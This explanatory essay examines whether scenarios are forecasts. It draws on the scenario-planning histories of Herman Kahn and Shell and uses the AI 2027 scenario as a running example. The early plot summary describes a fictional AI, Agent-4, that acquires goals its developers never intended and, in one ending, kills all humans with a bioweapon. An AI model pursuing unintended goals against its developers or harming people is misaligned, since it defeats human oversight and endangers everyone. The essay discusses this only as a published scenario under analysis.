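# Are AI Scenarios Forecasts? Scenario Planning, Forecast Scoring and AI 2027

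## How does a scenario differ from a forecast?

A scenario describes a course of events leading to some future state. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that later events can support or count against. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started writing scenarios in the 1950s, and oil companies, governments and climate scientists later took up the practice. Many people who write scenarios insist that they are not forecasting anything, while forecasters want claims that somebody can check. *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI published in April 2025, has features of both. It dates its main events and states that its goal is "predictive accuracy", but on the same page it says that it depicts "one of many possible futures".

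Those two phrases are compatible, because a person can describe one future out of many and also think it the most likely. But if events turn out differently, a reader who was promised accuracy may feel entitled to complain, while a reader who was shown a possible future can accept that it didn't happen.

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, from mid-2025 onwards. OpenBrain builds AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and uses them to speed up its own AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. In February 2027 China steals the weights of one model, the numbers that make up a trained system. By March OpenBrain has automated coding, and by September it has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human and has goals its developers never intended. In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence, and the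 story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and the AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers come in, OpenBrain switches to a design that humans can monitor, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence, which it uses in a way that is largely good for the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Dean was then a Harvard student, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

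*AI 2027* contains both scenario description and forecasts, sometimes a few lines apart. In the passage on mid-2025, it says that social media is full of stories about AI agents bungling their tasks in funny ways. This sets the scene well, but it would be hard to say what would count as it not happening. In a footnote to the same passage, *AI 2027* forecasts that coding agents in mid-2025 will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix real software faults. This forecast has a date, a number and a public test, so anyone can check whether it came true. A forecast can also be a probability. "A 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast even though one dry day doesn't refute it, because over many such forecasts we can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days.

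According to Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The Field of Scenarios*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967 reserved the word "scenario" for a sequence of developments and its turning points, and used "images of the future" for a description of the world at a later date. Practitioners now use "scenario" for both. *AI 2027* is a scenario even in the narrow sense, since most of it describes how one event leads to another.

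### Three questions about the future

In *Scenario Types and Techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. In *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, Hughes (2011) compared thirteen classifications and found that the field had never settled on one, though a similar distinction between probable, possible and preferable futures recurred.

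A family with a morning flight to catch can think in all three ways. If they reason that traffic is light at six and they will probably reach the terminal by seven, they have a *predictive* scenario. If they ask what they would do if snow closed the motorway or a child woke up with a fever, they are writing *exploratory* scenarios, which describe what could happen, not necessarily what is most likely. If they start from being at the gate by half past eight and work backwards to when the alarm has to ring, they have a *normative* scenario, which shows how to reach a desired future or avoid a feared one.

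Goeminne and Mutombo describe how Börjeson and colleagues subdivide each type of scenario. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which follow the most likely development, or what-if scenarios, which follow from a specified event. A what-if study is a group of forecasts that fork at that event, and its writers need not consider any branch the most likely. *AI 2027* has a similar structure, with a single storyline up to October 2027 and then a fork at OpenBrain's decision. On this account, forecasts work best in the short term, when outside factors are not yet too uncertain. *AI 2027* covers only a few years, but AI research speeds up enormously in that time, and *AI 2027* itself describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. Its short time span therefore doesn't guarantee that outside factors stay certain enough for a forecast.

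Exploratory scenarios usually cover a longer period and come in sets of structurally different futures. Some describe what could happen because of forces outside the user's control, such as changes in oil supply for an energy company. Others describe what could follow from the user's own decisions. Normative scenarios describe how to meet a target, either by adjusting the present system or by transforming it. When the system has to be transformed, planners often use backcasting. They describe a future 25 to 50 years away in which society has met the target, then work out what would have to change to get there.

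Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real studies to be hybrids of these types. Their example is the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which have predictive, exploratory and normative elements. Because one label may not fit a whole study, readers have to ask which of the three questions each part is meant to answer.

### What the word covers

Researchers disagree about whether predictive work should be called a "scenario". Börjeson and colleagues include it because many practitioners use the term that way, though they acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current State of Scenario Development*, put scenarios at the centre of futures studies because they think people must prepare for other plausible futures as well as the one they expect. They treat the expected future as one scenario among several.

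People have complained about the vocabulary of scenario planning since the field began. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, trace the complaints back to a 1968 RAND paper and argue that people should stop making them. They searched a library of work on scenario planning for statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", and narrowed the 405 results to 77 usable definitions. In these, "future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18, while "probable" was not among the 26 most common terms. From clusters of these terms they assembled a composite definition, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible narrative about the future and the outside forces that shape it, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Because the same few ideas kept recurring, they concluded that scholars broadly agree on what a scenario is.

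This is decent evidence of a shared vocabulary, but weaker evidence of agreement on whether scenarios are forecasts. Most of the library came from one tradition, intuitive logics, which the oil company Shell did much to develop. Spaniol and Rowland also sensibly excluded negative definitions, such as the statement that scenarios are different from forecasts, because a word count would otherwise have made "forecast" look like part of what a scenario is. As a result, we can't tell from the count how many writers think that *not* being a forecast is part of the meaning. Outside this literature, usage is still loose. *Untangling Scenario Terminology* (Berggren and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistencies in how people document scenarios for planning and for crisis exercises.

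*AI 2027* fits the composite well on narrative and outside forces but poorly on the requirement for a set of scenarios. Although its two endings differ a great deal, they share every event up to October 2027, so neither offers an alternative to a reader who doubts that AI will automate coding by March 2027.

### Plausible and probable

In these definitions, a "plausible" story is coherent and believable, which is different from being likely to happen. Spaniol and Rowland explain that planners care about plausibility because readers won't think through a story they can't take seriously, and the story is then useless for planning. Writers in this tradition build their stories by asking what would cause what, without working out the odds.

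The two qualities can pull in opposite directions. Take the theft of the model weights in *AI 2027*, and compare three claims:

- China steals the weights of a leading American AI model before 2030.
- It does so in February 2027.
- It does so in February 2027 by way of an insider's credentials, copying the model in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours.

The last version is probably the most convincing to read, because it shows how the thing might be done. It is also the least likely of the three. Every world in which it comes true is a world in which the other two come true as well, and there are many more worlds in which the theft happens in some other month or by some other route. In symbols, for a bare claim A and added details B and C,

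P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each added detail multiplies the story's probability by a factor of at most 1, so it can never raise that probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 50% chance to a theft occurring, a 10% chance to it occurring in February 2027 if it occurs at all, and a 20% chance to that particular method if it occurs then. The full story has a 1% chance (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2).

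Learning about a workable method may, however, be real evidence that theft is feasible, and a reader might reasonably raise their estimate from 50% to 60% after reading the passage. But that raises the probability of the bare claim, and the detailed version still can't be more probable than that.

The same arithmetic applies to whole plots. A chain of ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Even so, it may be more likely than any other equally detailed chain.

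### Mode and median

Statisticians call the single most likely value the *mode*. The *median* is the value that the outcome is as likely to fall below as above. With arrival dates the two often come apart, because a technology that doesn't yet exist can't arrive in the past but can be decades late. Here is an invented forecast, made in 2025, for the arrival of some new kind of AI system:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
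|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45%, thinly spread | |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 70% chance the system will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

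Someone who turns these beliefs into a story has to choose a date, and the story will look equally confident whatever date they choose. If they choose the mode, the story shows the most likely year, even though they think events will probably happen later. *AI 2027* calls its story "something like our mode" in its first footnote, with medians somewhat later.

### Two standards

People in the tradition of Kahn and Shell judge a scenario by how well it helps its users think, for example by bringing a neglected danger to their attention or making them drop an assumption they hadn't known they held. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, defines scenario planning as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. On this view, a scenario can be a complete success even if it never comes true.

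The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the researchers who follow him judge a claim about the future by how well it matches events. The claim must be precise enough for a neutral person to decide whether it came true, and someone must later check. A false prediction counts as a miss even if readers found it stimulating, and a prediction too vague to check gets no credit when something resembling it happens.

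Some writers want both scenarios and forecasts that are checked against outcomes. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, advises officials to treat forecasts about AI as material for scenarios. It notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. It also says that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose probabilities deserve trust, and recommends that analysts compare the predictions of influential models with what happens. These positions are consistent, because an official can prepare for a future without expecting it and still need to know how reliable a forecaster is before spending much money on the basis of a forecast.

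The distinction is harder to apply to a text that can be read as both a scenario and a forecast. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, only faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. If that month passes without one, a security team that used the story to rehearse for a theft of model weights still benefits from the rehearsal, but a reader who took the date as a forecast would have to record a miss. The miss may be small if its authors thought a later date more likely than not, but measuring it requires a probability, which a plot doesn't provide.

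## Why did Herman Kahn and Shell say that scenarios are not predictions?

Herman Kahn spent the 1950s and early 1960s working out how a nuclear war might start, spread and end, first at RAND and then at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he co-founded in 1961. He later turned to the long-term future of whole societies. Pierre Wack, an economist, directed the division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell that wrote its scenarios in the 1970s. Both men said that their scenarios were not predictions, but both also openly made forecasts. Their denial therefore did not cover all forecasting, and they had somewhat different reasons for making it.

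### Kahn's war scenarios

In a text on the Hudson Institute's website, Kahn describes a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a situation the analyst has in mind. An analyst studying nuclear war might write down how a local crisis begins, who responds and how, and where the fighting stops or grows. Writing this out at length gives the analyst a feel for the "branching points", where what happens next depends on someone's choice. The analyst can then go back and follow the other branches.

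Scenarios were useful in nuclear strategy because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, which left hardly any history to study. Kahn proposed using scenarios as artificial case histories. He also used them to replay real crises, such as Suez and Berlin, with different outcomes. And he thought they made analysts deal with details they could otherwise skip, such as who makes the first offer in a ceasefire negotiation, what the other side thinks it means, and whether the generals go along with it.

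A scenario can do all of this without being likely. Some critics said that only a paranoid person could think up such plots. Kahn answered that planners are responsible for the many ways things can go wrong, so they have to spend most of their time on unpleasant cases. Other critics worried that scenarios might be unrealistic enough to mislead people. Kahn answered that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that critics could hardly be certain what was unrealistic about a future nobody had seen. By that reasoning, nobody can tell that a scenario is realistic either. Kahn did allow that particular scenarios could be unrealistic, but said that critics should then attack those scenarios and not the method.

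Kahn called plausibility "a great virtue in a scenario", but he warned analysts against considering only the most plausible, conventional or probable cases. Much of history would have seemed implausible beforehand, and he thought that "a man who knew no history might not believe any" of it. Preparing only for the most probable case is also risky. If the most probable course of a crisis has a 30% chance, a planner who correctly identifies it and prepares only for it still has a 70% chance of being unprepared.

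Kahn also doubted that analysts could always find meaningful odds. In another essay on the Hudson Institute website, he contrasts a throw of fair dice or a horse race, where people can estimate reasonable odds, with an unexplored continent. There, an analyst may not know how many dice are being thrown, which horses are running, or even what counts as winning. Kahn thought we might then learn little from a probability except what the person stating it believes. But he didn't think every question about the future was like this, and he wrote that sometimes about the most useful thing an analyst can do is poll people with good judgment.

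### The surprise-free projection

When Kahn turned from wars to the year 2000, he used a method that looks much more like forecasting. Kahn and Wiener (1967), in *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, a paper in the collection *Toward the Year 2000*, proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They listed thirteen long-term trends, which they called the "multifold trend" and expected to last at least until 2000. These included urbanisation, growing affluence, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and an increasing capability for mass destruction.
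2. They divided the years since 1900 into blocks of thirty-three years and looked at the main events and changes in each.
3. They projected quantities such as population and gross national product (GNP), allowing for whatever theory and evidence affected current expectations. A naive continuation of current trends gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while their own projection was 6.4 billion.
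4. They combined the most likely predictions into one coherent picture, the "Standard World".
5. They wrote eight "canonical variations" on this picture. Two had more cooperation between countries, three were more inward-looking, and three had more disorder, though still no large war between the main powers.

They called a projection "surprise-free" if it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They left out possibilities such as invasions, revolutions, famines, depressions, new religious movements and a China growing at 10% a year. But they wrote that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises.

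The second step had given Kahn and Wiener a reason not to call their scenarios predictions. A surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have shown the West dominating the world, parliamentary government and Christianity secure, and most people optimistic. By 1933 there had been a world war, five major dynasties had fallen, communists had taken power in Russia, and the Great Depression had begun. Kahn and Wiener thought that probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of the events they listed.

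It may seem contradictory to call a future the least surprising one and also expect it not to happen. But suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty possible disruptions, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring by 2000. Then:

- The chance that none of them occurs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.
- The chance that one particular disruption occurs and the other nineteen don't is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.4%.
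- The chance that at least one occurs is about 88%, and on average two do.

The future with no disruptions is nine times as likely as any future with exactly one named disruption, so it is the mode. It is also much calmer than the future will probably be. Someone who always predicts the single most likely future can therefore make the same mistake every time, expecting too few disruptions.

### How close this comes to a best guess

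Kahn and Wiener described the Standard World as their "least improbable" alternative future, which is very close to calling it the mode, much as *AI 2027* does with its own story. Some of their numbers were ordinary forecasts, such as a "best estimate" of each large country's GNP in 2000, with a range around it. For the United States, which had a GNP of about $692 billion in 1965, the range ran from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, and their best estimate was close to the top. They also listed a hundred areas in which they said technological innovation would "almost certainly" occur.

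In the book-length version, *The Year 2000*, they said they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. But *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) points out that they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the technology estimates. They seem to have been predicting there, and definitely enough for other people to score the list later.

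The Standard World as a whole was different, partly because they claimed very little probability for it. They admitted that over long periods the "curve of probabilities often seems very flat", so that no course of events looks more likely than another, and that they had to make almost arbitrary choices to describe any future at all. It was different also because they deliberately left out surprises that they expected in some form. They offered it to sceptical readers as a norm to compare with and disagree with, and surrounded it with variations. The Hudson Institute kept this arrangement for a later study, in which *Hudson Standard World #1* was the first of ten alternative projections for 1975–2000.

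The main story of *AI 2027*, by contrast, is full of disruptions. This is consistent with looking for the mode, because an author who thinks a disruption is more likely than not should include it. But a surprise-free projection is likely to be too calm, while a story with many specific disruptions is likely to get the specifics wrong.

Readers may also forget what a baseline leaves out. In a discussion among the contributors to *Toward the Year 2000*, included in the book, Roger Revelle recalled an official American projection from 1935 that put the country's population at 165 million in 1990. The real figure had already reached 190 million by 1965. The projection's organiser had warned that it held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle everybody accepted the number and ignored the warning. For similar reasons, another contributor, Fred Iklé, was uneasy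 about the group concentrating on a single baseline. He noted that one RAND prediction for 2000, a defence against long-range missiles, already belonged to 1967.

Donald Schon went further and said that the group would "certainly be wrong", so it should ask how to organise predictions to be wrong effectively. Kahn thought that people who merely describe a future and turn out to be wrong are less responsible than people who recommend a policy. There is some truth in this, but a description can affect policy without recommending anything, particularly if officials read it. In his paper for *Toward the Year 2000*, Iklé said that without some way to evaluate predictions the enterprise would remain "essentially dilettante". But he did not think it was enough to check whether predictions came true, because people can make any number of true predictions that are trivial or useless.

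### Why Wack distrusted forecasts

Wack's colleagues in the French branch of Shell knew Kahn's scenarios and wanted to try them in business, but Shell's planners didn't copy him exactly. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history based on interviews with Shell's planners and executives, reports that the American school came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while a French school focused on what should happen. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland avoided both approaches and put plausibility first.

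Wack set out his reasons in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the first, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985), he wrote that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, "and that is what makes them so dangerous". Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. This works in quiet years, so managers learn to trust the forecasts. But the forecasts fail when managers most need them, when something changes so much that the company needs a new strategy.

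Wack's evidence came partly from American economic forecasters, who had done quite well for more than half of the period since 1970 but had made large errors on four occasions, all around recessions, recoveries or jumps in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack also showed a forecast of world oil demand that a major oil company had made in 1978. By 1984, actual demand was far below the bottom of the forecast range.

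Wack concluded that companies should stop trying to get better forecasts and make uncertainty part of their reasoning. His examples don't quite establish this. They show that people who forecast a single number or a narrow range missed the turning points, but Wack didn't look at forecasts that give probabilities, such as a 25% chance of a recession. He also chose his examples after the event, so we can't learn from them whether scenario writers would have seen the same turning points coming. But they do show why a company shouldn't base all its plans on one projection, as Shell had been doing.

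### The scenarios that changed nothing

In 1965 Shell introduced a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which planned the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. When Shell's planners looked further ahead, to 1985 and 2000, they concluded that those trends couldn't last. Oil had long been in oversupply, but demand was using up the spare capacity, the Middle East would have to supply most of the increase, and sellers would soon have more bargaining power than buyers. Improving the system wouldn't help much if the forecasts it relied on were likely to be wrong.

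Wack, then at Shell Française, had based his first scenarios on whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French government would liberalise its oil market. Combining these two uncertainties gave four scenarios. They were not very useful, since everybody already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce. Describing each in as much detail as a normal plan would also have almost quadrupled the work.

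The planners tried again in 1971 for the whole group. One scenario was surprise-free and came almost unchanged from the old planning system. In another, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take in 1975, and the world economy suffered. In a third, the economy grew at half the expected rate, and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power replaced some of the oil. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range. But when the planners presented them to top management, nobody could think of anything to do about them.

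Wack pointed out that the managers handled uncertainty all the time. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling where there might be no oil. For those decisions they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk, but the scenarios gave them only a list of things that might happen and no way to judge them. Wack called such scenarios "first-generation". He thought they were still necessary, because working through them showed the planners which apparent uncertainties were not really uncertain.

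Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Because the rain has already fallen, anybody who knows about it can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days after that, and at Benares two days later still. Wack accepted that a planner could forecast the future if all its elements were predetermined. But there are seldom enough of them, and he thought managers had a right to know how uncertain the rest was.

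### What the oil producers wanted

The planners studied the interests of each group in the oil market to find the market's predetermined elements. In the old projections, oil production rose to meet demand. Wack's team asked whether the governments that owned the oil would want to produce that much.

Shell's planners estimated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years, because companies would find more oil than they pumped, and then shrink. The number of years the oil would last at current production fell quickly in every 1971 scenario. Iran would therefore have good reason to stop expanding production and try to raise the price. Wack stressed that this wouldn't require any hostility to the West, and that the planners would do the same "if we were Iranian."

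Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but by the oil companies' logic, it would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985 and earning more money than its government could usefully spend. The extra money would sit in banks and lose value through inflation and devaluation, while oil left in the ground would hold its value. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, made the same argument publicly.

The planners then sorted the main exporters by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil revenue productively. No country had plenty of both, so the exporters that could produce much more oil had little reason to. Others, such as Indonesia with its large population, needed the money but couldn't produce enough. If Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, production might have risen as the old projections required.

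Meanwhile, total oil imports were growing faster. For many years they had risen by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger increases by the mid-1970s. American natural gas production had levelled off in 1972, too few nuclear plants were running, and companies had neglected coal because they expected nuclear power to replace it. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12% a year and its oil demand by some 20%.

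### The 1972 scenarios

In September 1972 the planners presented top management with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In the B family, there was somehow enough oil.

| Scenario | What happens | The planners' view |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Supply disruption, with private enterprise finding the solution | A family most likely |
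| A2 | Supply disruption, with governments intervening | A family most likely |
| A3 | Supply disruption with no solution, leading to an energy crisis | A family most likely |
| B1 | Some ten years of low growth hold demand down | Implausible, since a boom was starting and governments would seek growth |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions and the world muddles through | An artificial construct |
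| B3 | Supply rises enough to avoid any major change | Needs three miracles |

The B family described what many Shell managers already believed, and the planners wrote it to show what those managers would have to assume. B3, the "three-miracles" scenario, is the clearest case. The first miracle was finding the necessary reserves in every oil province, when Shell's exploration staff gave each one a 30% chance. If there were four provinces and the chances were independent, the probability would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. (Wack gives no number of provinces and says only that the chance was very small.) The second miracle was that producing countries would happily use up their oil for the benefit of consumers. B3 also left no spare capacity anywhere, so the third miracle was that no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand would ever require any.

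This persuaded top management to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Wack's team also presented the scenarios to the next level of managers, who seemed to appreciate them. But over the following months the team found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

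Wack explained that managers act within a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm". A manager who assumed that oil demand would grow steadily could find a scenario about scarcity interesting and still keep ordering tankers. From then on, the team mainly aimed to change this model, and no longer considered a good document enough. Wilkinson and Kupers quote Newland as saying, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded."

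### The rapids

The 1973 scenarios started from the disruption. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The calm river behind was the old oil market, and beyond the "rapids" ahead was a new environment the company would have to live in. The planners dropped the B family. They kept two broad ways in which countries might respond, through markets or government intervention. They expected most countries to mix the two, with West Germany closer to the market and France closer to intervention.

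Shell's managers were still enjoying a boom, so the planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. It took about five years to bring a new oil facility into service and about fifteen to pay it off. The planners regarded both scenarios as illusions, but used them to work out how much Shell would regret having prepared if the disruption came late.

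The planners told exploration and production managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and with them their traditional source of profit. They told refining, transport and sales managers that they would soon be in a low-growth industry, where a year or two of rising demand would no longer use up the extra capacity if they built too much. They also said that national companies would have to make more of their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently. Nobody knew when the shock would come, so the planners simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn.

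In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and any managers who still had doubts soon lost them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the oil price tripled after that year's Arab-Israeli war. These events don't show whether Shell was better off for having had the scenarios.

### Several scenarios and one prediction

Wack argued for writing several scenarios mainly because a single projection hides what the planner doesn't know. With several, managers can check whether a strategy works in more than one possible future. Shell asked its larger companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a further check. Managers can also look for their own views in a set of scenarios, and for this reason Wack thought it essential to include a surprise-free one, although it rarely comes true. Managers who saw only unfamiliar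 futures would probably reject the whole exercise.

This argument fits the A scenarios well. The planners didn't know how countries would respond to a shortage, so they described different responses. It doesn't fit the B scenarios, which the planners included to make the A scenarios more convincing. By 1973, every scenario that the planners took seriously contained the disruption, so they were predicting that it would happen, even though they described several possible consequences.

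Wack wrote that the team didn't know how soon the disruption would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react, "but we knew it would happen". The team made the disruption its surprise-free scenario. Kahn and Wiener had used that term for a world without major breaks, but Wack's team thought the least surprising future included one.

As this report uses the term, this is a forecast that oil prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s and that producers would restrict output for political reasons. It gives no price, and "rapidly" is vague, but it would clearly have been wrong if prices had stayed flat until 1980. The 1972 version also gave a date, which was about two years late. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that "one of the scenarios" anticipated the price rise. That would be a weak achievement, because someone who writes six different stories has a good chance of getting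 one roughly right. On Wack's account, the planners deserve more credit, because they put the disruption in all the scenarios they believed in.

Wack published that account twelve years after the embargo, and he may have remembered being more certain than he was, as people easily do. Wilkinson and Kupers write more cautiously that the scenarios of 1971 and 1972 "sketched the possibility" of a shift in power to the producers, though they agree that the 1973 set treated business as usual as implausible. The Ganges comparison also makes the forecast look safer than it was. Rain that has fallen has to flow downhill, but the Saudi government could have decided to pump more oil. Wack himself named two things that could have delayed the disruption: a huge new oil discovery in a country able to spend the money, and the seizure of producing countries by their customers. Shell's earlier study had named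 a third, something close to a worldwide depression. The planners had good reasons to think all of these unlikely, so a confident forecast was justified, but the outcome was not predetermined.

Shell now describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen", and adds that they don't show what will probably happen either. Wack's 1973 scenarios would not fit that description, because he was willing to predict the parts of the future he thought he understood. He objected to single-line forecasts that claimed to cover everything.

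Writing several scenarios also doesn't stop people from treating one of them as a forecast. Wack later thought that six had been far too many, and he opened his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), by recalling another futurist's set of six, which he had found "impenetrable". By the mid-1970s Shell usually wrote three, but Wilkinson and Kupers say this tempted managers to take the middle one as their best guess. From 1989 the planners normally wrote two.

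## How can anyone tell whether a scenario exercise worked?

If a scenario can succeed without coming true, its writers need another way to tell whether it did. In a book by Shell (2013) on forty years of its scenarios, Jeremy Bentham, the head of the scenario team, calls them lenses that help people see future prospects more clearly, make richer judgements and be "more sensitive to uncertainties". These claims are about the people who use the scenarios, so testing them requires comparing those people with similar people who didn't use them.

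Suppose a shipping company spends a week working through four stories about world trade. There are at least four things it could check afterwards:

- **Whether decisions changed.** Managers write down which ships they plan to order before the week starts, and do it again at the end. This is easy to measure, but the new plan may be worse than the old one.
- **Whether managers noticed events sooner.** The planners choose signposts, which are observable events picked in advance as signs that one scenario rather than another is unfolding. Someone then records when each office first reports one. They also have to count false alarms, because an office that announces a crisis every month will always be the first to notice a real one.
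- **Whether the outcome fell inside the range of the set.** The planners note the lowest and highest freight rates in their four stories and later compare them with the actual rate. A set that runs from nearly zero to a hundred times today's rate will pass and be useless, so the width of the range matters too.
- **Whether judgement improved.** Managers make forecasts before and after the exercise, and someone checks which were closer to what happened.

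The last of these measures the accuracy of the managers' forecasts rather than the stories. All four also need a comparison group, because managers may change their minds in any week they spend thinking hard about trade.

### Shell and the oil crisis

People usually cite Shell in the 1970s as proof that scenarios work. Shell's head of scenarios told EarthSky, a science news site, that scenarios had helped the company understand the decade's oil price problems "in advance" and so make good decisions. In Wack's account, too, the planners knew that a disruption was coming.

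Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the crisis began, and worked in the scenario team. The internal documents he describes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) show a more mixed record. A Shell study from January 1971 ruled out an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15, in its most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis". Jefferson says that he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with this, which would put the real price far above the top of Shell's range.

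The same book was more accurate about the kind of event to expect. All three of its A scenarios included breaks in the price and availability of oil before 1980. In May 1973 the planners followed it with a paper on a single scenario that threatened the industrialised world, and urged governments to prepare. Dated documents therefore show that Shell's planners warned of a disruption before the embargo. But they called the May scenario "an extreme assumption", which is hard to reconcile with Wack's later statement that they knew it would happen. They may have chosen cautious words for governments, or Wack may have remembered them as more certain than they were.

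Jefferson also dates "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, while Wack used the image for his 1973 scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Wack's archive, dates the start of work on the Rapids to 1971. Until someone settles the dates, it's risky to assume that Shell's managers heard everything in Wack's articles before the crisis. Jefferson's memories need the same caution, since he is reporting decades later that his own guess was the right one.

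Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traces how the story of Shell's success with scenarios spread. The business journalist Art Kleiner wrote an influential account of Wack in 1989, then ghostwrote the books in which two former Shell planners told the same story. Readers may therefore have mistaken these accounts for independent evidence. Fosbrook considers a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable, and reports that Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers all regard it as an urban legend that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. "Urban legend" seems too strong for 1973, since Shell had written a warning five months before the embargo, but it is a fairer description of the claim that the warning made Shell rich.

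### What the scenarios changed

Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, agrees with much of Fosbrook's criticism but argues from Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries, and in October 1973 Wack and his colleagues visited some of them. Turnbull also uses British government records to argue that former and seconded oil company staff brought scenarios and the idea of saving energy into the government's policy work.

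This is good evidence that scenarios changed what some people did, but weaker evidence that Shell needed them to anticipate problems with oil supply. As Turnbull notes, other oil companies also warned governments about shortages, and according to Andersson, BP had foreseen in a study that the oil producers might restrict supply.

The scenarios' clearest effect on Shell's investments was an expensive purchase. In 1973, two years after the scenario in which coal and nuclear power replaced some of the oil, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that the team's work had "resulted directly" in the investments in coal and nuclear. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought Shell's share in 1981. If we only ask whether scenarios changed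 decisions, the purchase counts as a success.

An outcome doesn't prove that the decision behind it was good or bad, because luck also affects outcomes. Jefferson says he used scenarios to talk Shell's chemicals planners out of an over-optimistic view of demand in the mid-1970s, and its refinery planners out of expanding in 1981. In his experience, the team mostly had this restraining effect. Not building an unneeded refinery can save a great deal of money, but it leaves no visible result, and we have only the adviser's word that the advice mattered.

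The team's record on noticing events was uneven too. In March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would overthrow him, but he says only one colleague on the team agreed. The scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. But Jefferson thinks Wack and Newland, the two most senior planners, paid too little attention to the danger and then prepared too late for the collapse in oil prices that followed. Wack and Newland had taken the "New Belle Epoque" seriously, a scenario of renewed prosperity that most of the team doubted.

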